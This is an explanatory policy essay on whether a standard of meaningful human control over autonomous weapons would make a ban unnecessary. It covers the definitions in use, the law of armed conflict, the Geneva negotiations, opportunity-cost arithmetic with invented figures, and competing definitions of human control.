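# Would a Standard of Meaningful Human Control Make a Ban on Autonomous Weapons Unnecessary?

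## Autonomous weapons, human control and the kinds of rule at issue

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and many governments and campaigners want a ban on at least some of them. Others want states to agree instead on a standard of "meaningful human control", under which people know enough about each attack, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for it. They think this standard would achieve everything that supporters want from a ban, so the effort now going into a ban is wasted. Whether they are right has become a practical question, because on 21 November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to write an international text on autonomous weapons and, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous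 weapons* (2026), put off deciding whether it will be binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that people still remotely control the drones that kill civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. But activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

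The Phalanx gun, which warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles, is a fairly old autonomous weapon. Programmers decide in advance what sort of object it should fire at. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) explains that once the crew has activated the gun, it selects and engages targets without further human action, though a crew member can press an abort button.

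Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Harpy homes in on the signals of enemy radars. The people who launch it choose the area to search but not the particular radar. In some loitering munitions, an operator on the ground locates the target, while in others the drone's own sensors do, according to *What are LAWS?*, a guide to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. If the operator picks the target, the munition is not an autonomous weapon.

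The American MQ-9 Reaper, by contrast, is a remotely piloted drone. Its crew may sit on another continent, but they watch the camera picture, choose the target and fire the missile. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, excludes such aircraft from the subject. Autonomy in this sense has nothing to do with how far away the crew is. Russell compares it to the autonomy of a chess program. Somebody wrote the program and somebody presses "start", but neither chooses the moves, which depend on positions that nobody has seen before.

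*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons select and strike targets. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed, sound or radar emissions. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to hit, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. Most of the argument about human control stems from this gap between what the user knows at activation and what happens later.

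A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to fit the definition. A naval mine that responds to the sound of a ship's engines qualifies, and so does a landmine, which the ICRC calls a rudimentary autonomous weapon. A missile does not qualify merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked. Nor does the ICRC count software that only recommends targets to people, although such software raises its own problems of control.

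Official definitions now agree on most of this. Sari (2026) quotes three, from the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and the chair of the expert group in Geneva, and all three define these weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. The expert group, formally the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), is where states work on the subject under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), its draft of December 2025, still covers a weapon if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, and the word "lethal" does not exclude a weapon that can be used to damage objects without killing anyone. Russell, by contrast, leaves out antimissile defences because they target missiles rather than people.

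UNODA's guide is out of date in stating that no commonly agreed definition exists. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. The definition covers a weapon that itself selects which members of a category to attack, such as any tank of a certain model. Another United Nations transcript from September 2026 distinguishes such a category from a specific group of targets that the attackers have themselves picked out, such as one formation they have identified. A weapon sent only against that group may fall outside the definition.

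Campaigners often use "fully autonomous weapons" to mean autonomous weapons used without meaningful human control. Other writers use the term more narrowly. The Strategist divides targeting into defining a class of targets, selecting a target and engaging it, and calls a weapon "fully autonomous" only if it does all three. By this count, Phalanx is two-thirds autonomous. The article's example of a fully autonomous weapon is Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films. A government that promises never to build "fully autonomous weapons" may therefore be promising a lot or almost nothing, depending on which definition it uses.

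### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe human control by a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon fires only after someone approves. The Patriot air-defence system, in the mode that The Strategist describes, selects targets itself but fires only when an operator presses a confirm button. With a person on the loop, the weapon fires unless someone stops it, which is how Phalanx works. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, as with a naval mine once it has been laid. By the definition above, a weapon is autonomous if people are on the loop or out of it, but not if it needs approval for every shot.

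The labels are useful, but they mostly describe whether a person has a button and what it does, not what that person knows or how much time they have. The Strategist points out that a supervisor on the loop has the option of control but no guarantee of it, because they may be distracted, dead, or so flooded with data that they cannot make a sound decision in the seconds available. Similarly, an operator in the loop who sees only a symbol on a screen and has a moment to react can press "confirm" knowing only what the machine has supplied.

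It can also go the other way. Suppose a navy releases a radar-seeking munition for twenty minutes over an empty stretch of sea, against a single type of warship radar. Nobody can call it back, so people are out of the loop, and yet the user has a good idea of what it will hit. Armed forces already rely on limits of this sort. According to the ICRC, they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians or with barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one spot, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. (Mines are the great exception.)

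The Strategist reports a Dutch argument that people can exercise meaningful human control in a "wider loop" by setting the targeting criteria, even if no one watches the weapon afterwards. Critics reply that "set and forget" is not control. A rule requiring a person in the loop for every shot would outlaw existing weapons such as Phalanx and anti-ship mines along with newer systems, unless it made exceptions for them. If control through targeting criteria were enough, the rule would permit weapons that have no confirm or abort button.

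The degree of human control over a weapon depends on more factors than the labels suggest: what kinds of target can trigger it, how large an area it covers and for how long, how many times it can strike, whether civilians are present, and whether anyone can supervise it and switch it off. These factors can differ between two uses of the same weapon on the same day.

### What the law of armed conflict already requires

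No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons as a class, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to every other weapon. Three of its duties, set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, come up constantly, and the ICRC holds that they also bind states as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only fighters and military objects. If enemy soldiers are driving ordinary utility trucks, an attacker may strike those trucks but not a truck of the same model carrying a fleeing family. The duty also protects fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them defenceless.

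Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a commander may not bring down an apartment block full of people to kill one sniper on the roof. No formula defines "excessive", so someone has to weigh the particular harm against the particular advantage before the attack, using the information available at the time.

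The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians. This includes checking the target, choosing suitable weapons, giving warnings where possible and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For example, a drone operator who sees a school bus pull up beside the target must hold fire if the resulting harm would be unlawful.

All these duties fall on people. A machine can measure and compare, but it has no legal obligations, and the commander who sends it out remains answerable. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to make the legal judgments at activation, before knowing exactly when, where or what it will strike. The ICRC concludes that the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what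 counts as a single attack and when an attack begins.

The law also distinguishes between a weapon and its use. It prohibits outright any weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that no one can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon that passes this test can still be used unlawfully. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike a certain type of troop carrier. Activating it where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, even if using the same weapon in an empty desert would be lawful.

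States are supposed to review the legality of their own weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each party, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use, so they must be able to predict how it will behave. If a modification changes what the weapon does, they must review it again. The ICRC notes that a system that keeps learning after delivery could need a new review whenever the learning affects how it selects or engages targets.

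The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. States have never agreed on a definition, and Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed how to ensure human control among their main disagreements.

### Bans, regulation and the rule of consensus

Talk of "rules for killer robots" tends to run together two separate choices, namely what a rule demands and whether it is legally binding.

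A ban is a legally binding prohibition of a class of weapons. It covers at least their use, and usually their development, production and transfer. Protocol IV to the Convention, adopted in 1995, for example, prohibits the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Regulation leaves a weapon lawful but sets conditions on its design, testing or use. Protocol III regulates incendiary weapons, with special limits on using them where civilians are concentrated. A two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. According to UNODA, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed one in 2023. He asked states to prohibit, by 2026, weapons that function without human control or oversight and that no one can use in compliance with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. The ICRC also wants a two-tier treaty but would draw the line between the tiers differently.

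A treaty, such as a protocol to the Convention, creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. A political declaration is a public promise that can be detailed and that governments may take seriously, but a state that breaks it has broken no law. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview of the expert group's work, shows that both options have been before the group since 2018. Some delegations have preferred to compile existing law and good practice in a non-binding document. Others have held that existing law is enough without further measures.

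A standard of control is any rule about how much human control a weapon or an attack must have. It can appear in any of these instruments and under other names. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the expert group's draft used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control". Such wording might serve as advice in a declaration, set a condition in a binding regulation, or define what a prohibition covers. For example, according to Digital Watch, the group's November 2024 draft included a ban on employing lethal autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A state can therefore support a standard of control whether it supports or opposes a treaty.

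These negotiations have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. Its parties agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, and then set up the expert group, which has met every year since 2017. For the latest round, the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let delegates work on the content of a rule while they still disagreed about whether it should be binding.

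The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and China are all parties, so any text that is adopted has at least their acquiescence, but it may have lost much of its content in the process. In the UN General Assembly, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. No single country could veto that resolution, but a General Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding. States that want a binding text and cannot get consensus may also negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as a large group did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, though it would bind only the states that choose to join.

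## The argument that a standard of control would make a ban unnecessary

A treaty that binds only the countries that join it may leave out the ones that build most of the weapons. That worry leads some critics of a ban to prefer a rule about human control that those countries could live with. Set out in full, the case for putting a standard in place of a ban needs five premises:

1. States can make a standard of control precise enough to tell which weapons and attacks meet it.
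2. The standard would cover what a ban would cover.
3. States that refuse a ban would accept the standard.
4. Having accepted it, they would comply with it.
5. Effort spent on a ban comes out of the effort available for the standard.

If the first four premises are true, a ban is unnecessary. The fifth is needed to show that working for a ban is a waste, because an unnecessary ban would do no harm if diplomats and campaigners could pursue both aims without extra resources. The premises also have to be true of the same standard. It is fairly easy to imagine a rule that every military power would accept, or one that would stop everything campaigners want to stop, but it is hard to find a rule that does both.

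Nobody seems to have made the whole argument in one place. Military lawyers, army officers and advisers to donors have each made parts of it, and some of what they say counts against the other parts.

### Who argues for which part

*Taming Killer Robots* (Cook 2019), published by the US Air Force's university press, makes the most developed case for a precise standard. The campaign group Human Rights Watch argues that states should ban fully autonomous weapons because they cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. Several legal scholars reply that existing law is enough. Adam Cook, an Air Force lawyer giving his personal views, takes what he calls a third position, that the weapons do not violate the law by their nature but differ enough from all earlier weapons to need an extra rule. They can act faster than people can follow and in ways their programmers did not foresee, and a hacker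 or a coding error could set them off. Cook compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% in minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another.

Cook wants meaningful human control as the extra rule, but he thinks the phrase is "useless, and potentially harmful" until somebody says what it means in practice. He proposes that lawyers reviewing a weapon weigh three things together, so that a weapon that does badly on one has to do well on the others. The first is time, meaning how long could pass between the moment people can no longer stop or redirect the weapon and its last possible strike. The second is geography, which includes what else is in the area, since a wide stretch of open sea may be safer than a few city blocks. The third is "discernment", meaning how well the weapon can pick out the right target and hold fire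 when it should.

An American air-to-air missile, the AMRAAM, does well on Cook's test. It flies for only a few minutes, within about 100 kilometres, thousands of feet up, and it tracks the target that the crew designated. An anti-personnel mine can remain active for decades and cannot distinguish a soldier from a child or a goat. Cook concludes that his test would ban such mines unless soldiers laid them only where there are no civilians and removed them once the fighting ended or civilians began arriving. A planned American vessel that could hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact falls between the two. Its designers could improve its result by having it contact an operator regularly or by shrinking its patrol area.

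So a standard of control can have the same effect as a ban, at least for a weapon as crude as a mine. But Cook doesn't say how much control is enough or how to weigh the factors in his test. He admits that the test would leave a large grey area that states would probably exploit, and that violations would be hard to punish. He replies that proportionality is just as vague and lawyers manage to apply it. That is a fair reply to the objection that courts cannot apply vague rules, but it does less to show that rival armies, each reviewing its own weapons in private, would agree on whether the submarine hunter passes.

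Diplomats have had the same trouble. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, attributes the halting progress in Geneva largely to disputes over the definitions of lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control. The expert group has since agreed on a definition of the weapon, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes. This is some evidence that states can reach precise wording by consensus, but the definition does not specify how much control is enough.

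Whether a standard would cover what a ban covers depends on the ban. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigning groups, wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and also any that target people (*Annual Report 2023*, 2024). A drone that searches one empty valley for ten minutes and fires only at people carrying rifles could do quite well on all of Cook's criteria, but the treaty would still prohibit it because it targets people.

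Three other critics of a ban think existing law is sufficient. Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, wrote the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* in 2018, after a meeting of the expert group. She argues that proportionality requires a moral judgment and machines are not moral agents, so the law in effect already forbids handing the decision to an unpredictable machine. She adds that good automation "under effective human control" can help soldiers obey the law. She wants states to share good practice in Geneva and apply their existing obligations, and she does not propose a new standard.

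Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who teach at the US military academy at West Point, go further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*. They argue that a treaty against indiscriminate autonomous weapons would add nothing to the law, that the states investing most heavily would stay out of it, and that law-abiding states that joined would lose a technology they might need in a war against those that hadn't. They do not offer a standard of control as the alternative. If existing law makes a ban redundant, it presumably makes a new standard redundant too. They also think the present political climate is wrong for any agreement that limits what states can gain from autonomy, and a strict standard would do that.

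*Warfare* (2026) draws the conclusion that Nasu and Korpela leave out, which is that rules setting reasonable boundaries on use are the better course because some states refuse to accept a ban. This is probably the most common reason for preferring a standard, and it has some force. But a state's refusal to accept a ban shows only that it might accept something weaker, not how much weaker the rules would need to be.

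Hardly anyone defends the premise that states would comply with a standard. Critics usually raise compliance as an objection to a ban, but it applies to a standard as well. *Beyond the Ban* (Loke, 2018), a Cambridge undergraduate dissertation, gives the example of a Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, that destroyed a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh and killed seven people. The Harop can work autonomously, and outsiders cannot easily establish whether an operator chose the bus. Inspectors can count mines in a depot, but they cannot tell from wreckage how much someone in a distant control room knew or decided. A ban that depends on the absence of human control has the same weakness, while a ban on weapons with some visible feature would be easier to police.

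### What effort on a ban might cost

The remaining premise is about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that people give up to pursue an aim. Critics of the campaign for a ban have at least three different losses in mind: diplomats' time, the attention of donors and researchers, and the lives that more accurate weapons might save.

The loss of diplomats' time fits the argument best. The expert group meets for a limited number of days, so when delegates argue about whether a rule should be binding, they have less time to work on its wording. But much of the work serves both a ban and a standard of control. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quoted a 2015 open letter that called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Anyone who wants that ban has to work out what meaningful human control is. According to Stop Killer Robots'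 *Annual Report 2025*, the coalition seeks a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. Its delegates spent part of that year commenting on the expert group's draft, where a standard of control would also appear. The work that serves only the ban is limited to the argument over legal force and the case for prohibiting weapons that target people even when someone controls them.

Philanthropists worry about the second loss. Some sceptics in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have argued that the idea of a ban distracts people from legal and technical work on safer weapons. This argument is close to the fifth premise. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, proposes a different alternative. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* told donors not to focus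 on a binding ban because other work was more tractable and more neglected. It recommended research on how military AI could lead to war between great powers or to nuclear escalation, along with confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that rivals take to avoid misreading each other.

In 2026 Founders Pledge looked back on this advice in *What happens when war gets automated?* The organisation had funded unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese before Presidents Biden and Xi publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and it regards the commitment as a result of years of such work. The resolution is a kind of standard of control, though a very narrow one, and the two rivals agreed to it without a ban. But the donors' money did not go into defining meaningful human control over conventional weapons, so this is evidence that a ban has competitors, not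 that a general standard is losing out.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, argued for giving the subject more attention in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). The post describes the problem as important, relatively neglected and still tractable, and says that measures short of an international agreement would probably do little. A critic commented on the post that donors should first compare the problem with other new military technology, such as hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyberweapons.

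The sums are small in any case. Stop Killer Robots became independent of its former host organisation in August 2025, and its accounts for the rest of that year show spending of about 481,000 Swiss francs. Only about 3,250 francs of that is listed under the Geneva meetings on the Convention. The coalition's 301 member organisations have their own budgets, so the full cost of the campaign must be higher. Still, moving half a million francs from one campaign message to another is unlikely to change what 128 governments can agree on. The time of ministers and their legal advisers is probably scarcer than money.

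### Lives that more accurate weapons might save

The third loss would be in civilian lives. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that machines could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and that a ban would prevent this. His 2013 paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, describes how soldiers commit atrocities out of revenge, fear, frustration or poor training, despite a century and a half of humanitarian law. In his view, a machine would only have to follow the law better than soldiers do, not be perfectly ethical.

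Arkin gives six reasons to think it could:

- It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- Its sensors may come to detect things on a battlefield that people cannot.
- It can operate without fear or anger.
- Designers can spare it "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to what one already believes. Arkin thinks this habit contributed to the disaster of 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.
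- It can combine information from more sources, faster, before firing.
- Working beside soldiers, it could record and report their abuses, and its presence might prevent some.

Arkin argues that if machines reach that level, using them may be a moral duty, and that under a ban soldiers would go on killing civilians whom the machines would have spared. He also doubts that a ban would work, and expects it to have about as much success as Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139. He would rather control how armed forces use the weapons.

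Arkin (2015) is more cautious than his allies or opponents sometimes suggest. His laboratory had built a prototype and tested it in simulation, which he called "baby-steps". He would confine the weapons to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, in wars between states and alongside human soldiers. He supported a moratorium on their development and deployment until researchers knew whether the humanitarian benefit was real, and he was not averse to a ban if that benefit proved unachievable. He also wanted people to be able to override the machines while they operate, to "ensure meaningful human control".

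Some replies accept much of this. The philosopher Robert Sparrow grants in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but he still finds it unethical, for reasons that do not depend on how many people die. Wallach, in *Piecemeal Arguments Against Banning Killer Robots*, objects that listing situations in which machines might outdo soldiers misses the central point. A machine may behave better than a soldier would in the same firefight but also make the firefight more likely, because it spares its own side's soldiers. An article on arms control in Communications of the ACM calls saving one's own troops the most obvious moral good of these weapons, but warns that it also makes wars easier to start.

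Loke estimates how many lives autonomous weapons might save and how many deaths they might add. About 90,000 people died in battle in 2016. Loke assumes, generously, that a tenth of those deaths involved forces that obey humanitarian law, and that autonomy would halve them, saving 4,500 lives. If the weapons also spread to everyone else and made the remaining fighting 10% deadlier, they would add 8,100 deaths. Loke admits that these are rough thought experiments, and a different assumption reverses the result. If law-abiding forces accounted for a fifth of the deaths, autonomy would save 9,000 lives and add 7,200 deaths. Fighters who ignore the law of war are also unlikely to obey a ban on using a weapon, so a ban would prevent the 8,100 deaths only if it kept the weapons out of their hands. Limits on production and transfer might do that, but a standard that covers only how armies use their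 weapons would not.

The Future of Life Institute's post does a similar calculation for nuclear war, which it says could kill between one and seven billion people in the first year. It cites estimates of the chance of such a war over the next few decades that range from about 0.5% to 20%. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its present value, they would cause between 500,000 and 150 million additional expected deaths. The critic in the comments answered that automation might prevent a quarter of the 87,000 deaths a year in conflicts involving states, or about 650,000 over three decades. The critic conceded that an increase of a tenth would outweigh this benefit, but thought the increase too pessimistic, partly because incidents in which few people die may be less likely to escalate. The answer depends almost entirely on how autonomous weapons affect the risk of nuclear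 war, and both the post and the critic are largely guessing at that effect.

Even if Arkin is right about the machines, his argument does not obviously favour a standard over a ban. If the life-saving weapon works only when nobody supervises it or sets tight limits on it, a strict standard of control would rule it out, just as a ban would, and the same civilians would die. If it works under meaningful human control, with the overrides that Arkin wants, a ban on weapons without such control would allow it. The lives count against a ban, and not against a standard, only if the ban prohibits more than the standard does, such as every autonomous weapon that targets people. Relying on those lives to prefer a standard therefore weakens the claim that it would do everything a ban would do.

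### A comparison with invented figures

An example with invented figures shows what the claim about wasted effort requires. Suppose a ban would bring a benefit of 100 and has a 5% chance of success, so its expected benefit is 5. A standard of control would bring a benefit of only 30, because it would be looser and would leave some weapons alone, but it has a 30% chance of success, so its expected benefit is 9. On these figures it is better to work for the standard, even though a ban would do much more good if it succeeded.

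The 30% estimate depends on governments that oppose a ban accepting a standard, and they may not. A government that wants weapons that react faster than people can, or that keep working when the enemy jams their communications, has the same reason to refuse a strict standard as a ban. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes this tension between the benefits of autonomy and the wish to keep control, and proposes replacing "control" with "command" to ease it. If opponents of a ban also resist the standard, the standard's chance might fall to 8%, which would make it worth 2.4.

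| Invented case | Ban | Standard of control |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of a ban accept a standard | 5% × 100 = 5 | 30% × 30 = 9 |
| They resist a strict standard too | 5% × 100 = 5 | 8% × 30 = 2.4 |

Negotiators could win the reluctant governments back by weakening the standard. The chance might then return to 30%, but the benefit would fall. If it fell from 30 to 10, the standard would be worth 3, still less than the ban. People who compare an unlikely ban with a likely standard tend to judge the standard's benefit by the strict version and its chance by the loose one.

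The example so far assumes that no work serves both the ban and the standard. Suppose instead that supporters of a ban have 100 days of work, and that they spend 60 of them on tasks that serve both aims: drafting definitions, collecting evidence of how operators lose control of weapons, and persuading ministers that the subject matters. The other 40 days go to the ban alone. Dropping the ban would then free only 40 days for the standard.

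The choice then depends on how much those 40 days would change. The totals in the table do not show this, because most of the standard's 30% may come from work that will go on regardless. Suppose that 40 extra days would raise the standard's chance from 30% to 33%, a gain of 0.9, and that without them the ban's chance would fall from 5% to 3%, a loss of 2. Dropping the ban would then make things worse by 1.1, although the standard is worth nearly twice as much in total. If the ban's chance fell only to 4.5%, the loss would be 0.5 and the switch would make things better by 0.4. A government or a donor deciding what to do next year therefore needs to know what extra effort would achieve on each side.

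Demanding a ban could also improve the odds of getting a standard. When one side wants a prohibition, a rule about control starts to look like the moderate option, and a government might accept it to relieve the pressure. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that in 2013 a UN special rapporteur, an independent expert, called for a moratorium, and that the call helped put the subject on the Convention's agenda. States now discuss how to control the weapons in that forum.

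A campaign for a ban could also make the standard less likely. Governments that fear a ban may treat every definition as a step toward one and fight over it. Cook quotes two American analysts, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who complained that calls to ban or regulate the weapons before anyone had agreed on what they were had added to the confusion over terms. Loke recounts that in 2016 China suggested that the Geneva meetings needed a specific definition of autonomy before going further, which others saw as a way to block progress. In the invented example, each percentage point on the standard's chance is worth 0.3, so a campaign for a ban worth 5 would have to lower that chance by about 17 points before it did more harm than good. That is a large effect, but not an absurd one in a body where a single government can block a text.

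### Whether states have to choose

Many supporters of a ban reject the choice between a ban and regulation. Loke argues that each depends on the other. A ban has the best prospects if its definition is narrow and precise, but such a definition leaves out semi-autonomous and supervised weapons, which can also do harm. By prohibiting only an extreme case, states may also seem to permit everything short of it. Loke would therefore add what the dissertation calls responsibility practices, ways of making governments, companies and individual researchers answer for what they build. In biology, for example, American rules require a review of some research that others could misuse. Loke also hopes that a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons will support both the ban and these practices.

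The dissertation also treats an agreed meaning of "meaningful human control" as one of the main requirements for a ban. If states cannot make the standard precise, that hurts the prospects of a ban built on it. If they can, they will have done much of the drafting for both the standard and the ban.

Others have reached the same position. *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, supports a ban but says that effective international legislation is necessary with or without one. The Future of Life Institute's post proposes prohibiting some well-defined classes of weapons, starting with small drones that kill people, and seeking agreements on human control and proliferation for the rest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommended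 a similar combination in 2024: banning the use of autonomous weapons independently of humans, agreeing on levels of autonomy, and making governments more open about the weapons they plan and deploy.

This argument is a good response to the claim that a ban and a standard are inherently rivals, but it is less convincing for a diplomat with one week of meetings left. Two rules can complement each other once they exist and still compete for negotiating time, and a government that would sign the standard alone may reject a package that includes the ban.

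Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute objects to the way both camps frame the problem. His 2026 article in the online publication Transformer, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, describes a "ban or bust" mentality that makes a binding treaty the only measure of success. He and a colleague found that policymakers were weighing many options. They differed over how restrictive the rules should be, whether to cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether treaties, political commitments or continued dialogue would most influence states' behaviour. Little of this comes out in public, because speaking time at the UN is short and governments keep their thinking confidential. Blanchard does not assume that more openness would produce a deal, since it might reveal either more agreement or more disagreement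 than states had realised.

His account also describes a disagreement about what happens after a modest success, which the arithmetic above leaves out. Some policymakers see even a non-binding declaration as a step in a longer process, because it can influence behaviour and prepare the ground for law. Others fear that a modest rule would prevent a stronger one, since governments could say they had dealt with the problem. If the first group is right, a standard makes a later ban more likely, and supporters of a ban should welcome it. If the second group is right, a standard makes a ban less likely, and that loss must be subtracted from its benefit. In the invented example, a standard that cut the ban's chance from 5% to 1% would lose 4 points. A strict standard would still be worth having, because it would gain 30 points, but one so loose that it gained only 3 would not.

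## Article 36 and the Center for a New American Security: two definitions of human control

How strict a standard of control is depends on what it requires of people in each attack. Two early definitions set different requirements. One came from Article 36, the British group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", and the other from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

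### Control over each attack

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) started as a criticism of British policy. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without anyone approving the attack, and that this could be entirely legal. The two positions are compatible if "human control" means only that somebody set up the mission. Article 36 replied that people always set some of a weapon's parameters, and that this is clearly not enough.

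The group listed three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place, and the reason for treating any specific object as a target.
- **Action.** A person has to start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for what happens.

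All three apply to each attack. An attack may include several targets, but Article 36 considers control no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

In 2016 Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 expanded this list in a briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They name four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users should have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the place where it will operate. Someone should act while that information is still current, with some way to intervene in time. And there should be accountability "to a certain standard". They argue that control also has to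 cover three periods: design and training before a war, the attacks themselves, and holding people responsible afterwards.

Roff and Moyes insist most firmly that people exercise control at the tactical level, where armed forces make decisions about particular fights, rather than at the operational level of a campaign or the strategic level of a whole war. They choose this level because the legal duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A general who approves a month of patrols does not control the individual strikes by doing so. A person must order each new attack and judge whether it is lawful before the weapon begins it.

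### Informed use of a tested weapon

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already use. They thought a definition that outlawed weapons nobody objects to would not win wide support, so they rejected a 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. It would have required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. They replied that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

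Horowitz and Scharre draw three components of meaningful human control from cases they consider to meet that standard. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. When soldiers storm a building, one commander has set the rules of engagement, another has ordered the raid, and each soldier decides whether to shoot. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. The first component is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The third is that the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give people effective control over its use.

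The two definitions have much in common. Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's "adequate" information to the rival demand for full awareness, and both sides deny that a person has meaningful control if they press a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no idea why they are firing.

The two definitions differ mainly in what people have to control. Article 36 requires control over each attack. Horowitz and Scharre speak of "the use of weapons" and leave open whether this means the particular attack, the rules of engagement or even the weapon's design. They don't require any means of stopping a weapon after launch, while Roff and Moyes want at least the potential for timely intervention. Horowitz and Scharre do insist on testing and training, which the 2013 list omits. Diplomats soon blurred the difference by dropping the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful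 Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people were using the shortened phrase to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over attacks.

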